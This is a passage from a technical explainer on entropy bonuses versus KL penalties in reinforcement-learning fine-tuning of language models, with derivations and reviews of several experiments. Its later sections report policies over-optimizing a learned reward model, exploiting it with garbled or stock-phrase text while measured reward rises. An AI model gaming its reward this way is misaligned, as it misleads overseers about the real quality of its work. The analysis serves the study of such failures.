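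The optimum under an entropy bonus is the maximum-entropy distribution when the only constraint is a given expected reward. Jaynes also argued that if observations persistently disagree with a maximum-entropy prediction, some further constraint is at work. Gibberish from an entropy-regularized policy is a disagreement of this kind.

A KL penalty represents existing knowledge as a distribution. The principle of minimum relative entropy, associated with the statistician Solomon Kullback, selects the distribution closest to a prior, in KL divergence, that fits some new information. In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson derived the principle from consistency requirements, including that the result must not depend on the choice of coordinates. If the new information is an expected reward, the selected distribution is π0·exp(r/β)/Z for some β. This policy maximises the KL-penalised objective,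 and a policy with the same expected reward but a smaller divergence would score higher, so no such policy exists.

In the million-string example from the previous section, the optimal policies under the KL penalty and the entropy bonus have the same expected reward of 0.94. The KL optimum is 2.0 nats from the reference model, the smallest divergence possible at that reward, and the entropy-bonus optimum is 6.6 nats away.

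### How large a reward would have to fill the gap

A reward can supply the missing information by giving natural text a higher score. To see how much higher, let f be the fraction of possible strings that are natural, and suppose that all of them score Δ points more than the rest. Under an entropy bonus of weight α, each natural string has exp(Δ/α) times the probability of any other string. For natural strings to make up a share s of the output, we need

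$$\Delta=\alpha\left[\log\frac{1-f}{f}+\log\frac{s}{1-s}\right]$$

In the million-string example, f is one in 10,000, so the first term is 9.2. A share of 99% adds 4.6, so the gap is 13.8α.

Real text needs a far larger reward gap. Responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow 50,000^100 possible strings, or about exp(1,082). If we assume that natural text has an entropy of 3 nats per token, about the same uncertainty as an even choice among 20 tokens, then roughly exp(300) of those strings are natural, because a long text from such a source nearly always falls within a set of about that size. The first term in the formula is the difference between the exponents, 782. A gap of 782α makes half of the output natural, and 787α makes 99% of it natural.

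| Length in tokens | log of all strings | log of natural strings | Gap for half natural | Same gap at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108 | 30 | 78α | 0.78 |
| 100 | 1,082 | 300 | 782α | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 10,820 | 3,000 | 7,820α | 78 |

The figure of 3 nats is an assumption, but changing it to 2 or 4 moves the gap for 100 tokens to 882α or 682α, which is still enormous. There is some evidence that the gap grows steadily with length. Cao and colleagues found that language models' loss on human text was mostly constant or slightly decreasing from one token to the next. A model's loss is also an upper bound on the true entropy of the text, so an estimate based on it would, if anything, understate the gap.

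A KL penalty supplies this gap automatically. If the reference model spreads 99% of its probability evenly over the natural strings and 1% evenly over the rest, the difference in β log π0 between the two groups is 787β at 100 tokens, and it grows with the length of the text.

A smaller α reduces the reward gap needed between natural and unnatural responses. At α = 0.001, the gap needed for 100 tokens is less than one point, which an ordinary reward could provide. But the reward has to provide that gap between natural responses and unnatural ones that do the task equally well. If a checker grades only the final answer, a garbled derivation with the right number at the end gets the same reward as a readable one, so no positive α is small enough.

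### Other places the information can come from

A KL penalty is not necessary for fluency, but something has to supply the information that separates natural text from the rest. A reference distribution is one source. A reward model trained on human comparisons is another, to the extent that it scores gibberish low. However, as Stiennon and colleagues noted, such scores mean little on text far from the reward model's training data, which is where an entropy bonus leads.

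A developer can also restrict the allowed outputs. If only 100 tokens are available at each step instead of 50,000, the gap for a 100-token response shrinks from 782α to about 161α, as long as the natural continuations are among those 100. With 20 well-chosen tokens per step, the gap practically vanishes, but someone still has to choose the tokens. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proposes a version of this restriction that applies only to the entropy term. According to the paper, pulling every token toward equal probability brings weak gains and a large bias, so the method calculates entropy over a smaller set of tokens that varies with the context. The paper justifies leaving out low-probability tokens on the grounds that the model is already pretrained. The information about language therefore still comes from pretraining, even without a separate reference model.

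The starting weights also provide information about naturalness while training stays near them. They don't appear in the formula for the optimal policy, so their influence depends on limiting the number of updates or how far those updates move the policy.

### Human-like play in chess, Go and Diplomacy

Games offer a test outside text, since a program can win without playing anything like a person. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried to build programs that played both well and like people. They took networks that imitate human players and added a search for better moves, with a penalty for departing from the imitation network. They measured how human the play was by counting how often a program's first choice matched the move a person had made.

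For chess, Jacob and colleagues used three existing imitation networks, each trained on roughly 10 million online games by players of a particular strength. For Go, they trained one on about 73,000 professional games. They searched with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores lines of play and divides its simulations between moves that have turned out well and moves to which the imitation network gives high probability. Earlier work had shown that this approximately maximises expected reward under a reversed KL penalty, which averages over the imitation network's moves. A single parameter sets the strength of the penalty, and they tried five values. The table gives the percentage of human moves predicted.

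| Players predicted | Imitation alone | Search, best setting | Search, weakest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rating 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rating 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rating 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

With the weakest penalty, the search predicted people's moves worse than the imitation network in both games and at every level. A moderate penalty gave better predictions than imitation alone, though the gain for the weakest chess players is marginal given a standard error of about 0.1. Some settings also won more than 90% of games against the imitation network while predicting people's moves better than it did. People play to win, so the reward also contains some information about human moves, and more about the moves of stronger players.

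Diplomacy is a game for seven players who submit their orders simultaneously, and Jacob and colleagues used the version in which they cannot exchange messages. Here they developed a new search algorithm, piKL-hedge, which maximises

$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

where u is the expected game reward, τ the human-imitating policy and λ the weight, which plays the part of β. The penalty has the same direction as in preference training. They tested predictions on 226 human games and playing strength in 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and about 6% in prediction accuracy. In a mixed pool of eight programs, it averaged 32.9% against 31.3% for one of the searches without a penalty,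 a small difference given standard errors of 0.7 points on each.

Jacob and colleagues also tested two programs trained by self-play reinforcement learning. One started from scratch and predicted only 29.1% of human orders. The other started from a human-imitating policy and predicted 37.8%, which they still considered poor. At least in this game, starting from human-like weights was not enough to keep play human-like through long training.

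The experiments support the idea that human-likeness needs information from people, but they don't compare the two regularizers directly. No program used a uniform distribution as its anchor, which would have been equivalent to an entropy bonus. Jacob and colleagues discuss that case only in theory. It leads to a quantal response equilibrium, in which the probability of an action falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the best one, regardless of how strange the action would look to a person. Even without a penalty, the Diplomacy search chose from at most 30 actions that the imitation policy rated most likely. Its options were therefore already derived from human play, and adding the penalty still improved its predictions.

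*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) extends the method to programs that have to cooperate with people. It improves a policy over many rounds of search and learning, but always measures the penalty against the original imitation policy. This is meant to keep the final policy from drifting away from human conventions, which could happen gradually if each round were penalized against the previous round's policy instead.

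### What a reference model gets wrong

A reference model has both good and bad traits learned from its training data. Korbak and colleagues list offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty among the traits that language models pick up this way. Under the KL penalty, two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, so training preserves any fault that doesn't affect the reward.

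The reference is itself an imperfect model of natural text. Cao and colleagues had base models with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia articles, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The entropy of the models' output rose as the output got longer, while their loss on human text stayed level. They suspect that a model occasionally produces a token it has rarely seen, which then derails the text that follows. Larger models hardly did better on prose. At the rate of improvement predicted for stories, cutting the error by a factor of 10 would take 10 billion times as much data. A policy that matched such a reference perfectly would show the same rise in entropy over long responses. Instruction-tuned models, which often serve as the reference in reward training, had lower entropy but higher loss on human text, and in the largest ones the entropy was too low.

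Likelihood under the reference model is also a poor measure of quality, even if the model is perfect. Consider 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a log-probability of −51, but nobody would call that result natural. A typical sequence has about 60 heads and a log-probability of about −67. Text can be too probable in the same way, for instance when it keeps repeating a stock phrase, and the likelihood term rewards such text more than ordinary prose. The entropy term of the KL penalty counteracts this by spreading probability over the far more numerous typical texts.

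The penalty also falls on good text that is unusual. Suppose the reference model finds the solution to a problem once in a million attempts, and the solution earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. With β = 0.2, the optimal policy produces it about once in 6,700 attempts. The reward would have to be 13.8β for the solution to appear half the time. The same arithmetic keeps gibberish out, because the penalty is the same for a brilliant answer and a garbled one if they are equally improbable under the reference model. Lowering β to about 0.072 would make the solution appear roughly half the time, but it would also weaken the penalty on every other departure from the reference model.

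## What an entropy bonus does to each next-token distribution

Most language-model code puts the entropy bonus in the loss, where it acts on one next-token distribution at a time. To produce that distribution, the network computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\exp(z_a)}{\sum_b\exp(z_b)}$$

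Raising the logit of token a raises π(a) and lowers every other probability:

$$\frac{\partial\pi(b)}{\partial z_a}=\pi(b)\big(\mathbb{1}[a=b]-\pi(a)\big)$$

where the indicator is 1 for token a itself and 0 for the rest. Differentiating the entropy with this rule gives the push that the bonus exerts on the logit of token a, per unit of α:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a}=-\sum_b\frac{\partial\pi(b)}{\partial z_a}\big(\log\pi(b)+1\big)=-\pi(a)\big(\log\pi(a)+H\big)$$

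The 1 drops out because the changes in probability add up to zero. The same steps give the push of the KL penalty, per unit of β:

$$-\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_a}=-\pi(a)\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}-\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

An entropy bonus raises the logit of every token whose probability is below exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the distribution, and lowers the others. At an entropy of 1 nat, the threshold is 37%. *STARE* (2026) also states this result as a lemma. The KL penalty instead lowers the logits of tokens whose probability has grown more than average relative to the reference model, and raises the others.

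Training usually starts with π = π0, so the log-ratio for every token and the divergence are both zero, and the KL penalty exerts no push. The entropy bonus, however, raises the probability of rare tokens from the first step. The table shows both pushes in the coffee example, first at the start of training and then for the policy that writes "the" 20% of the time.

| Token | π at the start | Entropy push | KL push | π later | Entropy push | KL push |
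|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.50 | −0.025 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.26 | +0.21 |
| mug | 0.49 | −0.014 | 0 | 0.20 | +0.13 | +0.29 |
| the | 0.01 | +0.039 | 0 | 0.20 | +0.13 | −0.49 |

At the start, the entropy bonus raises only the ungrammatical token "the". Later, "mug" and "the" have the same probability, so the bonus affects them equally, but the KL penalty raises "mug" and lowers "the".

Rewards also change entropy. According to *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), reinforcing a probable token tends to lower entropy, and reinforcing a rare one tends to raise it. Most sampled tokens are probable, so entropy usually falls during reward training.

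### A token with probability one in ten million

Suppose that a token has a probability of 10⁻⁷ and the entropy is 1 nat. The logarithm of 10⁻⁷ is −16.1, so the bonus pushes the logit up by

$$-10^{-7}\times(-16.1+1)\approx 1.5\times10^{-6}$$

per unit of α. This is negligible for one token, but a vocabulary has a great many tokens like it. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) reports that in the model Qwen2.5-7B, typically fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens have a probability above 10⁻⁶. If all of the tail tokens had a probability of 10⁻⁷, they would together hold 1.5% of the probability and receive a total push of 0.23. A single token with a probability of 1.5% would receive only 0.05. Spreading a given amount of probability over many tokens adds more entropy than giving it to one.

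The total matters because the logits all come from the same network weights, so they don't move independently. One small change in the weights, such as one that shrinks the differences between logits, can raise the probability of every token in the tail.

*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* describes the pressure on the tail in terms of probabilities instead of logits. The derivative of entropy with respect to a probability contains the factor −(1 + log π(a)), which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. At most 1/δ tokens can have a probability of δ or more, so in a vocabulary of V tokens, the factor is at least |1 + log δ| for at least V − 1/δ of them. With 152,064 tokens and δ = 10⁻⁴, the factor is at least 8.2 for at least 142,064 tokens. For a softmax policy, the pressure is weaker than this factor suggests, because the push on each logit is also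 multiplied by π(a).

The reward pushes on the same logits. In the derivation in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, its push on token a is π(a)A(a), where the advantage A(a) is how much the expected reward rises or falls if the policy chooses that token. Since both pushes contain π(a), the bonus prevails if choosing the token costs less than

$$\alpha\,\big(-\log\pi(a)-H\big)$$

For the token above, this is 15.1α, or 0.015 when α = 0.001. A token that ruins an otherwise correct answer lowers the reward by far more than 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. By this calculation, a small bonus should hardly raise the probability of such tokens.

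However, training computes the entropy bonus's push over the whole vocabulary at every step, while it only estimates the reward's push from sampled responses. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁷ almost never appears in one. GRPO also scores each response relative to other responses to the same prompt, so when all are right or all are wrong, the reward exerts no push and nothing opposes the bonus.

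### How small leaks compound

If each token has a chance ε of being invalid, a chain of T tokens contains no invalid token with probability

$$(1-\epsilon)^T$$

If the tail tokens have a total probability of ε at each step, the chance of sampling none of them in T tokens is (1 − ε)^T. For ε = 0.001, this chance is 60% at 512 tokens and 1.7% at 4,096. To keep it at 90% or more over 4,096 tokens, ε has to stay below about 0.000026. In a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, the average tail token must then have a probability below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

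The formula gives the chance of a good response only if a single invalid token makes everything after it invalid. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption when it argues that an error in a chain of reasoning often invalidates the rest, whereas a robot or a game character can usually recover from a bad move. The assumption is too strong for models that check their work. If a model recovered from 90% of its errors, a 4,096-token response with ε = 0.001 would be good 66% of the time instead of 1.7%. On the other hand, the formula keeps ε constant, whereas Cao and colleagues' finding that entropy rises over long generated texts suggests that one odd token makes another more likely.

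Compounding also weakens the reward's ability to offset the bonus. If only 1.7% of responses survive, avoiding an invalid token raises the chance of success by at most 0.017. On the same scale, the bonus's push on a token with a probability of 10⁻⁷ is equivalent to 0.015 at α = 0.001 and 0.076 at α = 0.005. At the larger weight, the bonus would outweigh the reward, more probability would leak to invalid tokens, and the reward would offset even less of the bonus. This calculation ignores how training averages and scales its losses, but it suggests why entropy might rise suddenly rather than settle at a slightly higher level.

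### Testing the bonus at different output lengths

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of length directly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, using PPO with and without an entropy bonus, and varied the maximum number of tokens in a response. The tasks were MATH, a set of competition problems, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target.

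Mild entropy bonuses of α = 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy at short token limits (512 for MATH and 32 for Countdown), but not at long ones. On MATH, every value of α reduced accuracy once the limit reached 4,096 tokens, and on Countdown even the smallest bonus no longer helped at 512 tokens. A stronger bonus of α = 0.01 lowered Countdown accuracy by 30 percentage points at the shortest limit. At 512 tokens, it lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, from 64.12% without a bonus to almost zero.

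The pattern fits the compounding argument, but the survival formula can't directly explain the lower scores. Huang and colleagues trained on samples from the full distribution but tested with top-p sampling at 0.7, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold 70% of the probability. Moving 0.1% or even 10% of the probability into the tail would not show up in such samples. The lower scores must come mainly from training, where derailed responses make the reward less informative, or from changes among the likely tokens. The policy that failed completely on Countdown must have changed far more than its tail.

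The main comparison used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model, with limits of 8,192 tokens for MATH, 512 for Countdown and 1,024 for following general instructions. For each model, the first two columns in the table give the percentage of correct answers, and the third gives a reward model's average score on the instruction task.

| Method | MATH, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B | Score, 1.5B | MATH, 7B | Countdown, 7B | Score, 7B |
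|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 51.1 | 2.5 | 0.00 | 71.4 | 31.7 | 2.07 |
| PPO | 57.0 | 64.1 | 3.24 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 2.88 |
| PPO with entropy bonus | 56.6 | 63.2 | 3.19 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 2.87 |
| Forking-Tokens | 57.2 | 62.8 | 3.32 | 73.6 | 72.9 | 2.85 |
| KL-Cov | 58.2 | 66.5 | 3.39 | 73.8 | 73.4 | 2.95 |
| Entropy over top 2 tokens | 58.3 | 66.3 | 3.82 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 2.97 |
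| Entropy over top 99% | 58.3 | 67.0 | 3.88 | 74.3 | 75.3 | 3.03 |

Forking-Tokens trains only on the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. At selected positions, KL-Cov adds a KL penalty toward the policy from before the latest update, rather than toward a frozen model. The coefficient of the ordinary KL penalty was 0 in all runs.

PPO with an entropy bonus of α = 0.001 did worse than plain PPO in four of the six comparisons and slightly better in the other two. All the accuracy differences were under one point. Each test set has 5,000 problems, and sampling error on a score can be as large as 0.7 points, so the table shows that the bonus had little effect, not that it was harmful. The evidence of serious damage comes from larger values of α.

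### Entropy over the plausible tokens

The last two rows of the table come from Huang and colleagues' own method, Trust Region Entropy. It picks out the most probable tokens at each step, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and computes the entropy bonus on those alone. One version always uses the top K tokens, and the other uses the smallest set whose probability reaches P. Writing this set as S and the rescaled policy as π_S, the push on a token in the set is

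$$-\pi_S(a)\big(\log\pi_S(a)+H(\pi_S)\big)$$

and on any other token it is zero. A scaling factor makes the largest possible bonus equal to that of the full vocabulary, which multiplies the bonus by about 17 when the set has only two tokens.

The method works best with small sets. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, sets of two tokens did better than sets of five or ten on all three tasks. For the version with a probability threshold, 99% was best. Raising the threshold to 99.9% included more low-probability tokens and lowered accuracy on Countdown from 67.0% to 65.7%. At 90%, the set was often too narrow.

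A set of fixed size can cause trouble where only one continuation makes sense, because with K = 2 the bonus still pushes the policy to give the second token as much probability as the first. On Countdown, the average probability of the top token fell to about 0.67 in the middle of training, compared with 0.99 under plain PPO. The threshold version recovered from a smaller dip and settled around 0.9. When one token holds 99% of the probability, the threshold version's set contains only that token, so its entropy and the bonus are zero.

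The largest gains were on the instruction task, where the threshold version raised the small model's score from 3.24 to 3.88. They are less convincing than the gains in accuracy because Huang and colleagues treat the reward model's score as the true objective and leave reward hacking out of their study. Scores on the reward model's own data ranged from −3.5 to 4.0, so the trained policy's average was close to the top of that range. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective kept the policy near the reward model's training data.

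### Large vocabularies and few right answers

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* approaches the same problem by bounding how far a trained policy can fall short of the best expected reward. Its first proposition shows that, without a bonus, the gradient of the expected reward is at most twice the policy's entropy. Learning therefore stops as entropy approaches zero, whether or not the policy has found good answers.

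The second proposition covers training with a bonus. If training stops when the gradient has size g, then for a vocabulary of V tokens, responses of T tokens and N\* optimal responses, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{g^2}{2\alpha C}+\alpha\log\frac{V^T}{N^*}$$

where C depends on the policy. The first term can be smaller than without a bonus, because the gradient enters as a square. The second term is the price of the bonus, and it increases with the size of the vocabulary, the length of responses and the rarity of optimal ones. It has the same form as the reward gap needed to make half of the output natural, with optimal responses in place of natural ones.

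For language models, however, the bound is too loose to prove any harm. With α = 0.001, a vocabulary of 150,000, responses of 3,072 tokens and a generous 3 nats of variety per token in the correct responses, the second term is about 27, but a right-or-wrong reward limits the actual shortfall to 1. The benefit is also doubtful, because C contains the square of the smallest token probability, which makes the first term enormous.

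A toy experiment in the paper involves a single choice among 100,000 actions. Optimal actions give a reward of 1, another 500 give 0.2, and the rest give nothing. The optimal actions and 500 random others start with higher logits on average, to imitate pretraining. An entropy bonus helped with 10 or 15 optimal actions but not with only one. A restricted bonus, which ignored the least probable 98% to 99.7% of actions, also helped in the sparse cases.

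The bias in the paper's second proposition is tiny here, although the paper presents this experiment as a demonstration of it. With a single optimal action and the tuned weight of 0.0007, the second term is 0.0007 × log 100,000, or about 0.008. A more likely explanation is that spreading probability over a few hundred promising actions is a better way to find the one good action than spreading it over 100,000.

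The paper's method for language models, AEnt, uses a restricted bonus of this kind and adjusts its weight during training. It raises the weight when the restricted entropy falls below a chosen range and lowers it when the entropy rises above that range. The paper compares AEnt with GRPO and with GRPO plus an ordinary entropy bonus on three models. The table gives average percentage scores over six mathematics benchmarks.

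| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-distilled-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 31.7 | 50.3 | 35.9 |
| GRPO | 45.0 | 61.6 | 51.4 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 45.2 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| AEnt | 46.8 | 64.4 | 54.2 |

The ordinary bonus did no harm here and may have helped slightly, even for the middle model, whose responses could run to 7,168 tokens. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that every bonus hurt on MATH at 4,096 tokens and above. The models, algorithms and weights differ, so maximum length alone is not enough to predict whether a bonus helps.

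Keeping probability out of the tail is also an unlikely explanation for AEnt's gains. In the toy experiment, the restriction left between 300 and 2,000 actions. In the language-model runs, it removed only the bottom 25% to 33% of the vocabulary, leaving at least 100,000 tokens, nearly all still in the tail. The maximum entropy drops from 11.9 to 11.5 nats. The adjustable weight doesn't obviously explain the gains either. In a separate test, a constant weight gave similar scores, although entropy and response length rose sharply partway through training.

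### An entropy explosion

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two weights on the entropy bonus. With a weight of 0.001, entropy fell early in training, much as it did without a bonus, but with 0.005 it exploded by step 40. Before training, when the model was given a competition problem, a few sensible tokens held almost all of the probability for the first token of its response. After entropy exploded, that distribution was nearly uniform over the vocabulary, with many meaningless tokens near the top, and the model's responses were mostly strings of unrelated tokens.

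A range that narrow makes a fixed weight hard to choose. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) likewise note that too small a weight fails to prevent collapse, while too large a weight makes the output excessively random. They add that developers have achieved strong results both with and without entropy bonuses.

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, SIREN, has three parts:

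- A top-p mask computes entropy only over the most probable tokens at each position.
- A peak-entropy mask applies the regularizer only at the positions with the highest entropy, which tend to be sentence openings and connectives where the reasoning can change direction.
- An anchor replaces the instruction to maximise entropy with a penalty of $(\bar H-H_a)^2$, where $\bar H$ is the average of the restricted entropy and $H_a$ is its value at the start of training.

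The anchor makes the regularizer raise entropy when it is too low and lower it when it is too high. The loss had no KL term, as in DAPO, an earlier training recipe. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The majority score is the accuracy of the most common answer among 8 or 32 samples, and the mean score is the average accuracy of single samples.

| Method | Majority score | Mean score |
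|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 39.9 | 21.3 |
| Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| With entropy bonus, α = 0.001 | 49.2 | 44.5 |
| SIREN | 54.6 | 46.1 |
| SIREN without top-p mask | 49.2 | 43.1 |
| SIREN without peak-entropy mask | 48.9 | 44.0 |
| SIREN without anchor | 44.3 | 30.6 |
| Anchor only | 52.3 | 43.6 |

The majority scores exaggerate SIREN's advantage. SIREN beat the best competing method by 6.6 points on AIME 2024, but that is a difference of two problems on a set of 30. Jiang and colleagues also used the test sets to choose which checkpoint to report for each method, as did the AEnt paper. SIREN's mean score, which depends less on a few problems, was 1.6 points higher than that of an ordinary bonus. SIREN also had the best averages on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and on Llama 3.1 8B, though its gains in mean score were smaller.

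Removing the anchor did the most damage. Without it, entropy rose far too high even with both masks in place and a bonus weight of 0.0001, a tenth of the weight at which an ordinary bonus had been stable. Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens was therefore not enough to control entropy.

### A reference distribution that moves with the policy

All three repairs bring back a weak form of reference distribution. The restricted bonus pulls the policy toward a uniform distribution over a set S of plausible tokens instead of over the whole vocabulary. In a pretrained model, S reflects knowledge of language, since nearly all the tokens that make up the top 99% of the probability are sensible.

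This reference is weaker than π0 in two ways, even before the policy changes. It gives every token in S the same target probability, whether people use it 90% of the time or 5%. It also doesn't penalize the policy for giving probability to tokens outside S. A KL penalty toward a uniform distribution over S would be infinite for any policy that did so, but these methods first rescale the probabilities within S, which removes the other tokens from the calculation. The bonus therefore no longer pushes the probability of those tokens up, but it doesn't push it down either.

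The set also changes during training. Huang and colleagues introduce it as the tokens that are plausible under the pretrained model, but their algorithm takes it from the current policy's logits, and AEnt and SIREN also use the current policy. The set can therefore grow. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 94%, 5.2%, 0.6% and 0.2%, and the threshold is 99%, the set contains the first two. If the bonus makes these two equally probable and nothing opposes it, the changes to their logits cancel, so the sum of the two logits stays the same. The four probabilities become 49.1%, 49.1%, 1.3% and 0.4%. The last two tokens gain probability even though the bonus doesn't change their logits, because two equal logits have a smaller total weight in the softmax than two unequal logits with the same sum. The first two tokens now hold only 98.2%, so the third joins the set, and the bonus begins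 to raise its probability from 1.3% toward one third.

If the set had come from a frozen model, the third token would have stayed out of it. Rewards normally oppose this kind of growth, and Huang and colleagues' runs with a threshold of 99% remained stable. But this process may be one reason SIREN's masks failed without the anchor. The anchor, a single number taken from the starting model, limits how much entropy the policy has but not which tokens the entropy comes from.

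The set can also shrink too far when the policy collapses. If the coffee policy writes "cup" 99.2% of the time and "mug" 0.7%, a threshold of 99% leaves only "cup" in the set, so the bonus disappears when diversity is nearly gone. A KL penalty would still raise "mug", because the reference model gives it 49%. An ordinary entropy bonus would also raise "mug", along with the tail.

A moving set also doesn't protect against gradual drift. If reward training teaches a policy to drop into another language or to pad its answers with a stock phrase, those tokens become the most probable ones, and the bonus then encourages variety among them. A frozen reference model would still give them low probability. The moving set has an advantage when the change is an improvement, because it doesn't penalise the policy for using a solution that the original model almost never produced. It also avoids running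 a second model.

Jiang and colleagues computed the original model's perplexity on responses from each trained model and found it consistently higher for SIREN than for training with an ordinary entropy bonus or none. They take this as a sign of more diverse exploration, but unnatural phrasing can also raise perplexity, so it is hard to tell useful change from drift. SIREN's accuracy rules out widespread gibberish, but its reasoning could still contain odd phrasing, since that has no effect on the reward.

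## Entropy bonus and KL penalty compared in training on human preferences

Most of the runs in the previous section used a reward based on checking the final answer. A reward model trained on human comparisons is easier to exploit because it gives high scores to some bad text, and a policy trained against it for long enough tends to produce that text. The measured reward then keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty as a safeguard against over-optimization.

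They trained models from Pythia, an open family that comes in many sizes, to summarize Reddit posts from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset. The algorithm, RLOO, draws several summaries of each post and reinforces each one according to how far its score exceeds the average score of the others. Both regularizers are part of the score:

$$\text{KL penalty:}\quad r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

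$$\text{Entropy bonus:}\quad r(x,y)-\frac{\alpha}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the summary. With both terms in the reward, the comparison avoids the mismatch between reward terms and loss terms. But the two terms treat length differently. The KL penalty is a sum over tokens and the entropy bonus is an average, so on a 40-token summary, the bonus is 40 times smaller than the corresponding sum would be. Trying a range of values for α, as Çağatan and Akgün did, makes up for some of this difference.

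GPT-4o-mini compared each model's summaries with the dataset's reference summaries, and the measure of quality was how often the model's summary won. The models wrote their summaries by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

### Results by model size and learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. The 1-billion-parameter model won 30–35% of comparisons before reward training.

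| Model | Regularizer | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | Strong with a well-chosen β |
| 1B | Entropy bonus, every α | 10⁻⁶ | Over-optimized |
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ | Won 50–55% in the stable runs |
| 1B | None (α = 0) | 10⁻⁷ | Won about 50% |
| 2.8B | KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | Strong |
| 2.8B | Entropy bonus, every α | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Over-optimized, no better than before training |

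The 1B run without an entropy bonus did about as well as the stable runs with one. The gap of at most five points is too small to credit to the bonus, because each setting has only one win rate and no spread over random seeds. Huang and colleagues' instruction-following runs, which also used a reward model and no KL penalty, gave nearly the same scores with and without a bonus.

The 2.8B results are worse for the entropy bonus. The lower of the two learning rates was a twentieth of the rate that worked with a KL penalty, yet the policy still over-optimized over the same number of steps. Greedy decoding never picks a tail token, so the most probable tokens must have changed.

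Çağatan and Akgün plot reward, entropy and divergence for a 6.9B model at learning rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷. These curves track training but don't measure summary quality.

The divergence from the starting model gives some idea of what went wrong. With a well-tuned KL penalty, it rose at first and then grew only slowly, while with an entropy bonus it grew almost linearly. The 1B and 2.8B policies ended up at nearly the same divergence, but only the 1B policy wrote good summaries. A developer who stops training at a fixed divergence could therefore stop too late for one model and too early for another.

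A KL penalty does not always prevent over-optimization either. One of the KL-penalized runs over-optimized, and it differed from a successful run only in β. Çağatan and Akgün note that small changes in β can have large effects, and that each model needs its own value even on the same dataset.

### How the KL penalty pulls the policy back

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to what happens when the policy starts to write unusual text. A KL penalty reduces the effective reward of a summary that is improbable under the reference model, and such summaries are the ones that a reward model is most likely to misjudge. An entropy bonus depends only on the policy's own probabilities. Here are three 40-token summaries with invented log-probabilities, and with α and β both set to 0.05:

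| Summary | −log π per token | −log π0 per token | Entropy term | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, at the start of training | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Garbled | 3.0 | 9.0 | +0.15 | −12.0 |
| A stock phrase, repeated | 0.1 | 4.0 | +0.005 | −7.8 |

Suppose the reward model overrates the garbled summary by five points. The KL penalty more than cancels the error, while the entropy bonus adds to it. As the policy shifts further toward such text and spreads its probability more thinly, −log π grows, and so does the bonus. The KL penalty also grows, as long as the text's probability falls faster under the reference model than under the policy. The penalty is zero when the two models agree and increases as they diverge, so it pulls the policy toward the reference model, whereas the entropy bonus pulls it toward the uniform distribution.

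The entropy bonus does discourage the stock phrase, which earns 0.045 points less than the ordinary summary, so it counters over-optimization when the policy settles on one high-scoring formula. In the Pythia experiments, however, entropy rose in the over-optimized runs. In the successful runs, the entropy bonus fell and then levelled off.

Çağatan and Akgün read this pattern as a sign that the bonus makes over-optimization worse, but the correlation alone can't establish that. A policy that has learned to exploit the reward model with garbled text will have high entropy whether or not the bonus caused it to do so. The normalized bonus in the table is also so small that it may have had little effect either way, leaving the policy to follow the reward.

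### Reversing the sign and limiting the updates

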